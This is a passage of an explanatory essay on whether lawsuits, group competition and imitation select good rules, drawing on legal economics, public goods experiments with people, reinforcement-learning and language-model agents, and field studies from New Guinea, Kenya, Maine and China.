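Even if lawsuits did select efficient rules, those rules could be bad for many people. Suppose a factory could filter its smoke for 100,000 dollars a year, or 50 nearby households could protect themselves for 1,800 dollars each, for a total of 90,000. The efficient rule lets the factory emit smoke and leaves the households to protect themselves. A household that lives on 18,000 dollars a year would lose a tenth of its income, while the factory's owners might barely notice the price of a filter. The rule is efficient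 whether or not the factory compensates the households.

Efficiency is a better guide to welfare when people don't know which side of a dispute they will be on. If every driver is equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, a rule that lowers the total cost of accidents also lowers each driver's expected cost. It may not do so for people who never drive, since they can still be run over. Rubin's theory also works best when people could end up on either side, because both sides then have similar interests.

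Some of Rubin's examples show how far the two standards can diverge. He counts minimum-wage laws, rent control and court rulings against "unconscionable" contract terms as inefficient. Many of the recent rulings he criticises affected poor people who could not afford a lawyer, and government agencies or volunteers often provided one. Someone who gives extra weight to the welfare of the poor might count such rulings as progress. Rubin would reply that these rules can hurt the people they are meant to help, and he cites a study in which tenants were worse off when the law required landlords to guarantee that housing was fit to live in. Settling the matter would require measuring what happened to the tenants, not just total costs.

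People who cannot sue have even less influence. Under the old common law, marriage partly suspended a woman's legal existence. Rubin notes that legislation, more than court decisions, gave wives in the United States the right to buy and sell land.

### Cheaper lawsuits with AI

Thompson applies Rubin's and Priest's argument to generative AI, which he expects to make lawyers more productive and therefore cheaper to hire. People write more complete contracts when drafting costs less, which leaves fewer gaps for courts to fill, but they have less reason to write careful contracts or settle disputes when trials are cheaper too.

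In contract and property law, these effects work against each other. Thompson expects fewer lawsuits over commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where any gap in a contract can be expensive, and more over commodities and mass-produced consumer goods. In tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs between people who usually have no contract, only the effect on trials matters, so he predicts more trials and a faster move towards efficient rules. The largest changes could come in areas such as environmental harm, if high legal costs have kept especially bad rules in place there.

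Thompson also considers whether AI will flood the courts with baseless claims. In his model, such a flood would not affect the law, because someone who knows his claim is baseless either gets a settlement or drops the case once the other side hires a lawyer. Judges never rule on these claims, so the claims create no precedents.

His argument is theoretical, and a faster process does not necessarily lead to better law. If AI doubled both rates of challenge in the first two-state example, to 20% and 60%, the long-run share of efficient rules would still be 75%. If all the rules were inefficient at the start, the efficient share would reach 69% after five periods instead of 50%. But an efficient rule would last 10 periods on average instead of 20, and people would find it harder to plan around the law.

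Cheaper trials could even weaken selection. In the earlier example, the parties settled the 60,000-dollar claim and took the 200,000-dollar claim to court. If AI halved their combined trial costs to 10,000 dollars, both claims would go to trial. People would then challenge inefficient rules more often only if those rules also caused more disputes. If they challenged efficient and inefficient rules equally often, and judges remained indifferent, only half the rules would be efficient in the long run. And if Landes and Posner are right about precedent, a rush of lawsuits could entrench some bad rules sooner.

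The result also depends on who gains most from cheaper lawyers. When the well-funded interest challenged 40% of efficient rules, and 30% of inefficient rules were challenged, 43% of rules were efficient. If AI mainly helped people who could not previously afford to sue, and challenges to inefficient rules rose to 60%, the share of efficient rules would rise to 60%. If it mainly helped the well-funded interest, and challenges to efficient rules rose to 80%, the share would fall to 27%.

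## Experiments with people and with artificial agents

Laboratory experiments let researchers set payoffs as precisely as in a model, but observe how real people behave instead of assuming it. Most experiments on competition between rules use a public goods game, a social dilemma that people play for small sums of money. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, including those who put in nothing. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to its contributor.

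When people play this game repeatedly and cannot punish one another, contributions usually collapse. Researchers have therefore let players punish one another, move between groups and compete with other groups. They have mostly measured welfare by what the players earn.

### Moving to a group that punishes

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose which rules to play under. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment and several follow-ups. The 84 participants played in populations of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, they chose between two communities that ran the same public goods game, with 20 tokens per person and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. In one community, people kept these. In the other, they saw what each member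 had contributed and could spend tokens to punish or reward one another. A token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1. After each round, everyone could see the earnings in both communities.

In the first round, 37% of participants chose the community with punishment, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the other community. By the last round, 93% chose it and contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average, while cooperation in the other community had broken down. From the fifth round on, people who contributed at least 15 tokens in the community with punishment earned more than people who contributed 5 or fewer in the other.

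This is close to what supporters of selection would predict. People could see which rule paid better and moved to it, which left the whole population better off. But earnings alone could not have started the process, because the free riders in the community without punishment did best in the first round, with 49.7 tokens on average. The process began with the 13% of participants who joined the punishing community at once, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish people who gave less.

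Newcomers then adopted the local habits, as Boyd and Richerson assume in their models. In more than a quarter of moves into the punishing community, the newcomer went from contributing nothing in the previous round to contributing everything. Most newcomers also started punishing immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving it to others. In the last ten rounds there was so little to punish that high contributors who punished earned only about 1% less than those who didn't. Henrich and Boyd had argued that when the loss is this small, even weak conformity can keep people punishing.

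Gürerk also tested rewards and punishment separately. A community with punishment alone did as well as one with both. In a community with rewards alone, cooperation fell to a low level, because contributors mostly rewarded other contributors, which did little to change the free riders' behaviour. In another version, participants first read about the results of earlier sessions. They joined the community with punishment more readily, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment. People may therefore adopt a good rule faster if they can see its long-run results as well as its early losses.

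The original experiment had only seven populations. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. They counted a replication as successful if, in the last round, most people chose the punishing community and its members both contributed and earned more than the others. This happened in five of the cities. In the other two, Warsaw and Oxford, people in the punishing community contributed much more but did not earn significantly more, and in Oxford only 64% of participants ended up there.

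In the last round of the Oxford experiment, members of the punishing community contributed 14.4 tokens on average. With those contributions and no punishment, they would have earned about 48.6 tokens, 8.6 more than people who don't cooperate at all. They actually earned 42.6, so punishment used up about 6 of the 8.6 tokens gained from cooperation.

The length of the experiment also matters. In all seven cities, people in the punishing community earned less than the others during the opening rounds. If the experiment had ended after four rounds, punishment would have looked like the worse rule in every city. In Oxford, the early gap was 6.7 tokens a round and the later advantage about 3, so the community needed roughly ten more rounds to make up its losses. A group of poor families might not be able to wait that long.

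The experimenters also supplied both rules and made punishment cheap, since a punisher could spend 1 token to destroy 3. Lo Iacono and colleagues note that nobody knows how expensive punishment could become before people stop preferring it. The pot benefited everyone in the community and harmed nobody outside it, so a rule could not succeed by exploiting outsiders.

### When people punish cooperators

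Punishment worked in these experiments because people mostly used it against free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that people do not use it this way everywhere. They ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, including Boston, Melbourne, Athens and Muscat. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and nobody could leave their group.

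Students in different cities punished free riders to a broadly similar extent. They differed much more in "antisocial punishment", which means punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat, and in some cities people punished generous players as harshly as free riders. When players could punish each other, the average contribution in each city ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, and in some cities the opportunity to punish did not increase cooperation.

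Revenge seems to partly explain antisocial punishment. People who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to punish cooperators more in the next round. They could not know who had punished them, but cooperators were the obvious suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to punish benefits a group only if people also have strong norms of cooperation. If so, punishment cannot fully explain where good norms come from, because it works only where some of those norms already exist.

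A comparison of cities cannot show whether low cooperation causes antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that low cooperation may instead be a result of antisocial punishment. In the paper's experiment, the researchers controlled how many people cooperated, and more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. But the participants played in pairs, and people may feel more pressure to conform in larger groups.

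The effect of punishment also depends on the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) compares two games played in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the ordinary public goods game, antisocial punishment again undermined cooperation. In the other game, the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received. Punishment raised contributions and earnings in that game, and people used it less. One likely reason is that a free rider there cannot benefit from other people's higher contributions, because his own low contribution limits what he gets.

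It also matters who does the punishing. In a later experiment, the economist Ernst Fehr and his co-authors found that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the penalties. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between punishing one another and paying for an organised punisher. Most chose the organised punisher, even though they had to pay when there was nobody to punish, if cooperators who did not contribute to punishment were penalised too. Nobody could then stop paying without risking a penalty, so the supporters kept one another in the arrangement. The same threat could presumably keep people paying to enforce a useless rule.

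Being able to leave may protect generous people from antisocial punishment, because they need not stay with neighbours who punish them for their generosity. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite similar experiments in Germany and Turkey that confirmed the main findings of the 2006 study, even though Istanbul was among the six cities with the most antisocial punishment in the 2008 study. But the experiments differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

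### Enforcing a wasteful rule

In all these games, contributions benefited the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which contributions reduced the group's total earnings. Groups of four played for 20 rounds, and each player could contribute up to 20 of 30 units per round. Each unit contributed returned 0.2 to every player, so the contributor lost 0.8 and the other three gained 0.6 between them. Contributing was generous, but the group lost 0.2 per unit, so the players would have earned most if nobody had contributed.

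People contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 when they could punish one another. In a second version, each unit contributed returned exactly 1 to the group, so contributions neither helped nor harmed it. Punishment still raised contributions from 1.6 units to 5.6.

In the wasteful version, people who could punish earned 10.8 units less over 20 rounds. Their extra contributions account for the whole difference, since they contributed 2.7 more units per round at a loss of 0.2 per unit. The figure therefore leaves out what people lost through punishment itself. Each penalty point took 1 unit from the punisher and 3 from the target, destroying as much as a contribution of 20 units.

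Most punishers said they wanted fairness or higher contributions, but people may flatter themselves when they explain their motives. Abbink and colleagues therefore asked 115 other people to read the instructions and rate how appropriate each contribution would be. These raters could earn an extra 10 dollars by giving the most common answer, so they had a reason to predict what others would say instead of giving their own opinion. More than half said that contributing nothing was very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for everyone. Some raters saw records of earlier games, and those who saw more punishment tended to condemn zero contributions more strongly.

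Abbink and colleagues compare these contributions to Christmas presents, which can be both generous and wasteful. Participants seem to have followed a norm of sharing that usually does good in ordinary life, even though it did harm in this game. Some may also have had a personal moral commitment to generosity, which the experiment could not reliably distinguish from a shared norm.

The results support the theoretical claim that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, but the harmful norm was fairly weak.

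| Experiment | Units returned to the group per unit contributed | Could people leave? | Average contribution with punishment, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gürerk | 1.6 | yes | 91% |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 1.6 | no | 29% to 90%, depending on the city |
| Abbink and colleagues | 0.8 | no | 17% |

The experiments also differ in group size and participants, so the table does not show the effect of any one feature on its own. Still, people contributed far less when contributions did harm than in most of the games where contributions were useful. They considered the consequences to some extent, but not enough to stop the waste.

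The wasteful norm also faced no competition. If people had been able to move to a group without punishment, as they could in the 2006 experiment, they would have seen that its members earned more. They might then all have left the punishing group, just as people in the 2006 experiment moved to the group with punishment because its members earned more.

### Groups that compete for money

Groups can also compete directly. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, studied how competition between firms affects trust between people. A firm whose workers cheat one another is more likely to fail if it has many rivals, so the theory of cultural group selection predicts more cooperative norms where firms face stronger competition.

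*The origins of human prosociality* describes a laboratory experiment in which a group received its share of the pot only if it contributed at least as much as another group chosen at random. This made contributing riskier, yet people contributed more than in the ordinary game, and their contributions did not decline over the rounds. They also reported more trust in other people afterwards. In the paper's survey data, trust was also higher among people whose firms faced more competition, and it rose when people moved to more competitive industries or when competition increased in the state where they lived.

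The laboratory result is useful because the researchers decided who faced competition, so the result cannot be due to trusting people choosing competitive jobs. In Choi and Bowles's model, war favours hostility to outsiders, whereas these participants became more trusting of people in general. Competing for money, without violence, may encourage the cooperation found in parochial altruism without the hostility.

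But higher trust does not guarantee higher welfare, because a contest can make people both more cooperative and poorer. In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 80 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. Without competition, each group contributes 20 tokens, and together they end up with 184. With competition, one group contributes 40 and the other 50. The first loses the contest and keeps only the 40 tokens it held back. The second has the 30 it held back and 80 from the pot. Together they end up with 150, although both contributed at least twice as much as before. If they had matched each other's contributions, neither would have lost its pot, and they would have gained from the contest.

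No group in the laboratory took over another or passed its norms on to new members. People may have contributed more simply because they could lose their whole share of the pot by holding back a few tokens. The experiment shows that competition can quickly change what people do, which is only part of the theory of cultural group selection. It does not show whether cooperative norms would last after the contest ended.

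### Rules with no direct use

Researchers can give artificial agents any rules and have them play for far longer than people will sit in a laboratory. One line of work uses these agents to study rules that seem pointless. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does, as with a speed limit.

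Their main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow presumably flies just as well. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. These customs still matter a great deal to the Awá. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

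Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its rules. If a village enforces only the rule against theft, a woman may not learn whether her neighbours will help her until someone robs her. If the village also enforces a dress code, she can see every day whether her neighbours are willing to punish people who break rules.

In the simulations, each group has 100 members. Some always punish when they witness an offence, and the others never do. In an important case, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. In a silly case, the victim has nothing at stake. Members don't know how many punishers there are, but they learn from each case. They can leave the group permanently, which is worth 0.

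Suppose 80% of members are punishers, but after a false rumour one member believes that only 40% are. She holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen four punishers among ten bystanders. At 40%, she expects to lose 0.2 whenever she is the victim in an important case, so she may leave a group that would protect her. If she first sees ten more cases, eight of them with a punisher, her estimate rises to 12 in 20, or 60%, and she has good reason to stay. If nine of those ten cases concern silly rules, she can learn this while risking a loss in only one.

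The benefit disappears if silly rules reduce members' payoffs too much. If 95% of cases are silly, members go through 20 cases for every important one. A punisher who loses 0.02 in each case by signalling that she is willing to punish therefore loses 0.4 per important case. But she is the victim in only half of the important cases, so with 80% punishers she gains an average of only 0.3 per important case. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when the loss from each signal was 0.02, while groups with few such rules lasted. When the loss was small enough, groups with many silly rules coped better with false alarms. They also broke up faster when the share of punishers really had fallen too low, and their members were better off leaving.

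These results assume that silly cases are added to important ones without taking time away from them, that everyone knows the rules, and that nobody switches between punishing and not punishing. The group in the model also excludes the people who have to obey the rules, so the burden of obedience doesn't count. A custom such as footbinding would look very different if the model included the burden on the girls. The simulations can explain why a group might benefit from harmless rituals, but they give no reason to think that every apparently pointless rule is harmless.

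*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea with agents that learn by trial and error. Eight agents at a time move around a grid and eat berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent has eaten many berries and can hardly tell which one caused the loss.

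Some populations have a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that eats one then looks a different colour to the others. If another agent hits it with a "punishing beam", the eater loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15. An agent that punishes one that has broken no taboo loses 20 points, and its victim still loses 35. Other populations have the same taboo and a second one on a harmless berry.

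Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it with one taboo, and avoided it better with two. The second taboo gave them more practice in punishing offenders, which made their punishment more accurate. Some populations with one taboo later relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but populations with two did not. However, the second taboo also led to punishment that served no direct purpose, and adding it raised the group's total points only in the middle stages of learning.

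The experimenters did the hardest part themselves by identifying the poisonous berry and building the taboo against it into the game. The agents only had to enforce it. The experimenters also rewarded agents for punishing offenders, which removed the problem of who would bear the burden of enforcement. The agents could tell the useful taboo from the silly one only by the poison's delayed effects. If the game had contained only the silly taboo, they would probably have learned to enforce that too. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how such norms emerge.

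### Rules among language models

Large language models can discuss rules as well as follow them, and since 2024 researchers have run experiments with populations of them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had models repeatedly decide how much to give to one another. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Being able to punish raised earnings only in the Claude groups. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking matters less now than the finding that the same selection process led to different norms depending on the model.

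In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), paired agents each picked a name from a list and scored if they picked the same one. No agent could see the whole population, yet the populations came to share a single name as a convention. The populations also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents initially had no preference. This can happen if agents switch to one name slightly more readily than to another after a failed match, because over many meetings that small difference can decide which name the population adopts. A committed minority of agents could also overturn an established convention.

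A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only when they interact. But the experiment could not show whether populations tend to find better conventions, because all the names were worth the same. Testing that would require one name to be worth more than the others, as tool-sharing was for the ten farmers.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose repeatedly between a community with sanctions and one without, a choice like the one in the 2006 experiment. Some models established and sustained cooperation, some cooperated at levels that fluctuated or declined, and others stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often did worse than ordinary ones. The 2006 result depended on a few people who punished free riders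 at their own expense, and a population of agents may have no such members.

Even agents that do well in such games may be drawing on their training text, which probably includes many descriptions of public goods games and of how people ought to behave in them. Points also have no value to a language model outside the game, so its stakes are even less realistic than the few dollars a student plays for.

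Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, invented norms that models are unlikely to have read about. A newcomer agent joins two others who discuss difficult exam questions. For example, the group's norm might be to write "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others refuse to share their reasoning and don't explain why. The newcomer has a good reason to learn the norm, because it answers more questions correctly when the others help.

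Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they used a leading model. They did better with an added component meant to work out the norm and edit their answers to fit it, but the results varied widely with the model and the kind of norm. In another test, the other agents had habits that nobody enforced, such as including a particular symbol. Newcomers copied these habits along with the real norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. The copying continued even when the experimenters penalised it.

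Agents that copy indiscriminately could spread a successful group's bad habits along with its good rules. But Wynn and colleagues chose the norms themselves, and the established agents could not change them or lose members to a rival group. To find out whether competition among such agents favours good rules, researchers would have to let the agents propose their own rules and leave groups whose rules serve them badly.

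## Field studies of customs in small communities

In real communities, people make their own rules and live under them for generations, with their food, marriages and sometimes lives at stake. Researchers cannot assign customs to villages at random, so they rely on interviews, old records and comparisons between neighbouring groups.

### How often groups die out

If useful rules spread through conquest, how fast they spread depends on how often groups die out. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated this rate from anthropologists' reports on New Guinea in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* Turchin summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, where one anthropologist estimated that war killed 35%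 of men, 18% of clans disappeared per generation. A clan typically disappeared when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

This process spreads customs slowly. Suppose a custom fully protects clans from dying out, clans without it die out at the median rate, and surviving clans replace them in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by 20% per generation, so the custom takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. If it only halves a clan's risk of dying out, this takes about 1,150 years. Soltis and colleagues estimate that a single useful custom takes at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

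Group extinction is therefore much too slow to explain changes that happen within a lifetime. The Enga rules that limited warfare, for example, broke down within a few years once young men had shotguns. If rules improve quickly, people must be copying one another, changing the rules on purpose, or moving between groups.

The extinctions also don't show that better customs won. Richerson and colleagues, two of whom worked on the New Guinea study, acknowledge that the cases contain little information about which customs competition might have favoured. Groups can die out for reasons unrelated to their customs. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulates customs that make no difference to survival, and finds that frequent extinctions still affect how much groups differ and how fast their culture changes.

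Richerson and colleagues consider the Nuer and Dinka of southern Sudan more informative. Among the Nuer, customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, helped hold together larger tribes, which could send more men into a fight. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory and absorbed many Dinka. Here we know which custom won, but it won by producing larger forces, which doesn't show that Nuer families lived better than Dinka families.

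Turchin adds that wars in New Guinea were mostly fought between clans of the same language group. The island has over 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole language groups rarely died out. If clans that speak the same language also share most of their customs, few customs can spread or disappear when one clan defeats another.

Long-term estimates also suggest that many customs change slowly. Researchers can estimate how often related peoples have changed a custom from family trees of their languages. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* reports a median rate of 2.9 changes per 10,000 years, or about one every 3,400 years, across 48 cultural traits from three other language families. Some customs change faster, such as where married couples live. Austronesian peoples whose couples lived with the wife's family switched to living with the husband's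 at a rate of about once every 500 years.

A custom may change slowly because it works well or because nothing pushes people to replace it. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* compares Bantu and Austronesian societies and finds that traits closely tied to the environment change more slowly than social and political ones. A bad way of getting food probably has severe consequences at once, while the damage from a bad inheritance rule may be harder to see. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* suggests that several social arrangements may also work about equally well. Selection may therefore preserve good farming methods more reliably than good ways of treating people.

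### Cooperation and raiding in Kenya

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for the effects of competition in the present norms of four herding peoples of northern Kenya. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana compete for pasture, water and livestock. If competition between culturally distinct groups has shaped their norms, they should think it right to help strangers who share their culture, and less important to help those who don't.

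To measure cultural similarity, Handley and Mathew asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how to behave. They then calculated cultural *F*ST, the share of the variation in answers that lay between groups. If 80% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size accept a norm, the average is 60%. The variance between the groups is then 0.2² = 0.04 and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the *F*ST is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. In Kenya, cultural *F*ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples.

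Participants also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another people. When *F*ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would approve of cooperation fell by nearly half.

This matches the prediction, but groups that live further apart also differ more, with a correlation of 0.93 between distance and *F*ST. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance once they accounted for *F*ST, but the effects of two such closely correlated variables are hard to separate. Ross and Atkinson (2016) had warned that gradual changes in customs across a region can produce apparent differences between groups, which would leave less scope for selection between them. In Handley and Mathew's favour, differences in raiding norms predicted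 cooperation best and were less closely related to distance.

The study recorded opinions at one time, so it could not show one group's norms replacing another's. In one exception to its main pattern, the Rendille approved of cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they shared more culturally with that clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the Samburu's friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have shaped this norm by deliberation.

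Turkana norms are much less favourable to outsiders. They forbid raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana but encourage raids on other peoples. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, a study of 88 Turkana raids, found that raiding parties of several hundred men held together partly because people punished free riders. Handley and Mathew report that a warrior's age mates may beat and fine him for cowardice.

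Elders know how many men die and periodically try to negotiate peace. Handley and Mathew argue that if people designed norms for their own benefit, they would have stopped the raids, so competition between groups explains the norms better. If they are right, competition has produced peace among a million people but also deadly raids on their neighbours.

But some people may gain from raiding even if most lose. Glowacki (2020), in *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions*, describes herding societies where men may have several wives. Men there often cannot marry until after 30, when they have enough wealth for bridewealth, and the many young bachelors can make conflict with other groups more likely. A young man without cattle may therefore have reason to raid, while a married elder has reason to keep the marriage rules that make young men wait.

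### Lobster fishing in Maine

Lobster fishermen on the coast of Maine also defend territories, but with far less bloodshed. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) traces the history of the fishermen's rules. The law requires only a state licence to set traps, but in practice a fisherman also needs the acceptance of a "harbor gang", usually a group of 8 to 50 boats from one harbour. If an outsider sets traps in the gang's waters, members warn him and may then cut his lines, which is illegal.

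Some of the rules that spread were useful to a fisherman even if nobody else followed them. Others involved a social dilemma, because a fisherman who followed them alone would lose catch to the rest.

| Rule | Effect on a fisherman who follows it alone | How it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Vents that let small lobsters escape from traps | saves time and money | fishermen copied one another; state law in 1978 |
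| Notching the tails of egg-bearing females, so that nobody may sell them | costs him little | fishermen copied one another; state law in 1948 |
| Minimum and maximum sizes | loses catch | state law in 1933, during a crisis |
| Limits on the number of traps | loses catch | four islands in the 1970s; regional votes after 1995 |
| Limits on new fishermen | has little effect unless the others agree | votes in six of the seven regions |

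The first two rules spread easily, but the social dilemmas took much longer to solve. Reformers first proposed the size limits in 1905, but the law passed only after catches and prices had collapsed and nearly a third of lobstermen had left the industry in four years.

Trap limits were even harder to agree on. When everyone sets more traps, each trap catches fewer lobsters and the fishermen do more work. But fishermen in the north-east wanted a limit of 400 and those in the south wanted 1,600, and bills failed in 17 successive legislatures. Four close-knit island communities eventually set their own limits. In 1995, the state divided the coast into seven zones with elected councils, and rules could become binding in a zone with a two-thirds vote. Within three years, every zone had a limit of between 600 and 800 traps.

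Harbour gangs rarely die out or split, and fishermen rarely move between them. Waring and Acheson therefore conclude that useful rules spread between gangs mainly through imitation, although they found few documented cases. In 2002, for example, the fishermen of Isle au Haut saw how well two other islands were doing with legally protected zones and asked for one of their own, but didn't get it. Legislators and fishermen also introduced the zones and binding votes deliberately to fix problems, so the improvement did not come from competition alone.

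Fishermen who adopted such rules seem to have gained. On Swan's Island, a limit of 475 traps cut costs and raised incomes. The size of the benefit to the lobster population is harder to judge. Maine's catches have been high for decades, but Waring and Acheson credit favourable ecological conditions as well as the conservation rules, and there was no otherwise identical coast without the rules for comparison.

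The island zones harmed some people by keeping mainland boats out, and limits on entry make it harder for newcomers to earn a living. Territories can also change hands by force. Around 1960, fishermen from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began to set traps near its mouth. After years of trap cutting, they took a share of those waters from their former owners.

### Ellickson's hypothesis

Harbour gangs resemble the communities Ellickson had in mind in *Order without Law* (1991). His hypothesis is that close-knit groups develop norms that maximise the total welfare their members get from everyday dealings with one another. A group is close-knit if its members can all put informal pressure on one another and news about people's conduct travels easily. The hypothesis does not imply that members share the gains equally or that outsiders benefit.

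Ellickson's main evidence came from the cattle ranchers of Shasta County. In some parts of the county, the law held owners liable when their cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land, while in others it usually did not. Ranchers everywhere followed the same norm that an owner should control his animals and put right any serious damage they did. A neighbour who found a stray would usually telephone the owner and might feed the animal for a few days without asking for money. People kept rough mental accounts of such favours. Neighbours hardly ever sued. If an owner kept letting his cattle stray, they gossiped about him and, as a last resort, might threaten to harm the animals.

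Ellickson argued that this norm was efficient because a cattle owner could usually prevent damage more cheaply than his neighbours could. Putting up with small losses also saved everyone the trouble of claiming for them, and the losses roughly evened out over the years. His argument is plausible, but he didn't measure how well the ranchers would have done under another norm.

His study of whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries compared several norms. Crews often disputed who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed. Those hunting right whales, which are slow, usually agreed that a whale belonged to a crew only while it was attached to their boat. Sperm whales are faster, dive deep and swim in groups, so it could be better to harpoon them with floats tied to the harpoons and collect them later. Crews hunting them often let the first harpooner keep his claim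 as long as he stayed in pursuit. Off Cape Cod, whalers killed finback whales that sank and washed ashore days later, and whoever found the body received a small reward for reporting it.

Each of the three whaling norms Ellickson studied rewarded the work that mattered most and was simple enough to settle disputes at sea. Each also suited a different kind of hunting, which is better evidence than a single efficient norm would be. But Ellickson knew the norms before he explained them, and a clever observer can find some advantage in almost any custom.

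Ellickson acknowledged that none of these norms limited how many whales the crews killed. A crew that held back would mostly have left more whales for its rivals. By reducing quarrels, the norms may have helped crews to kill more. The norms could be good for the crews of the day but bad for almost everyone else they affected, because much of the loss from the killing fell on later whalers, Arctic peoples who depended on whales for food, and the whales themselves.

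The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996) that norms are often inefficient even for the group that follows them. Nobody has the authority to revise a norm, so it can stay the same after circumstances change. Members may also know things that others don't, or hold out for a norm that favours them. Suppose two neighbours split the cost of a fence equally, which suits them while both keep cattle. If one sells his herd, the fence is worth much more to the other, but whoever proposes a new split will look greedy.

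Posner later suggested, in *Law and Social Norms* (2000), that people follow many norms to show that they would make reliable partners. A custom can serve this purpose because it is a burden, whether or not it benefits anyone. Ellickson's hypothesis is most convincing where members face the same problem repeatedly, can easily see the results and are about equally likely to be on either side of a dispute. The ranchers came close to meeting these conditions. Posner's objections are stronger where circumstances change quickly or members' interests differ.

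### Customs that harm the people who keep them

Footbinding in China was a custom of families who knew one another's daughters well. A mother usually began to bind her daughter's feet when the girl was between about five and eight, bending the toes under the sole and forcing up the arch. Binding was very painful and left the girl with a limp for life. In the seventeenth century, the country's Manchu rulers tried to forbid the custom and failed.

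Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, used the marriage market to explain why footbinding lasted so long and ended so suddenly. The reformers' pledges changed what parents expected other families to do, whereas an imperial ban did not. The theory predicts that such a custom will hardly change for a long time and then collapse once enough families give it up together. Mackie cited figures from Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, where the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899, and the practice had ended by 1919.

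The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates surveyed over 1,800 elderly women in rural China for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They argued that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still to spin, weave and do other handwork, which earned money for their families. When factories made this work less valuable, parents had less reason to bind their daughters' feet.

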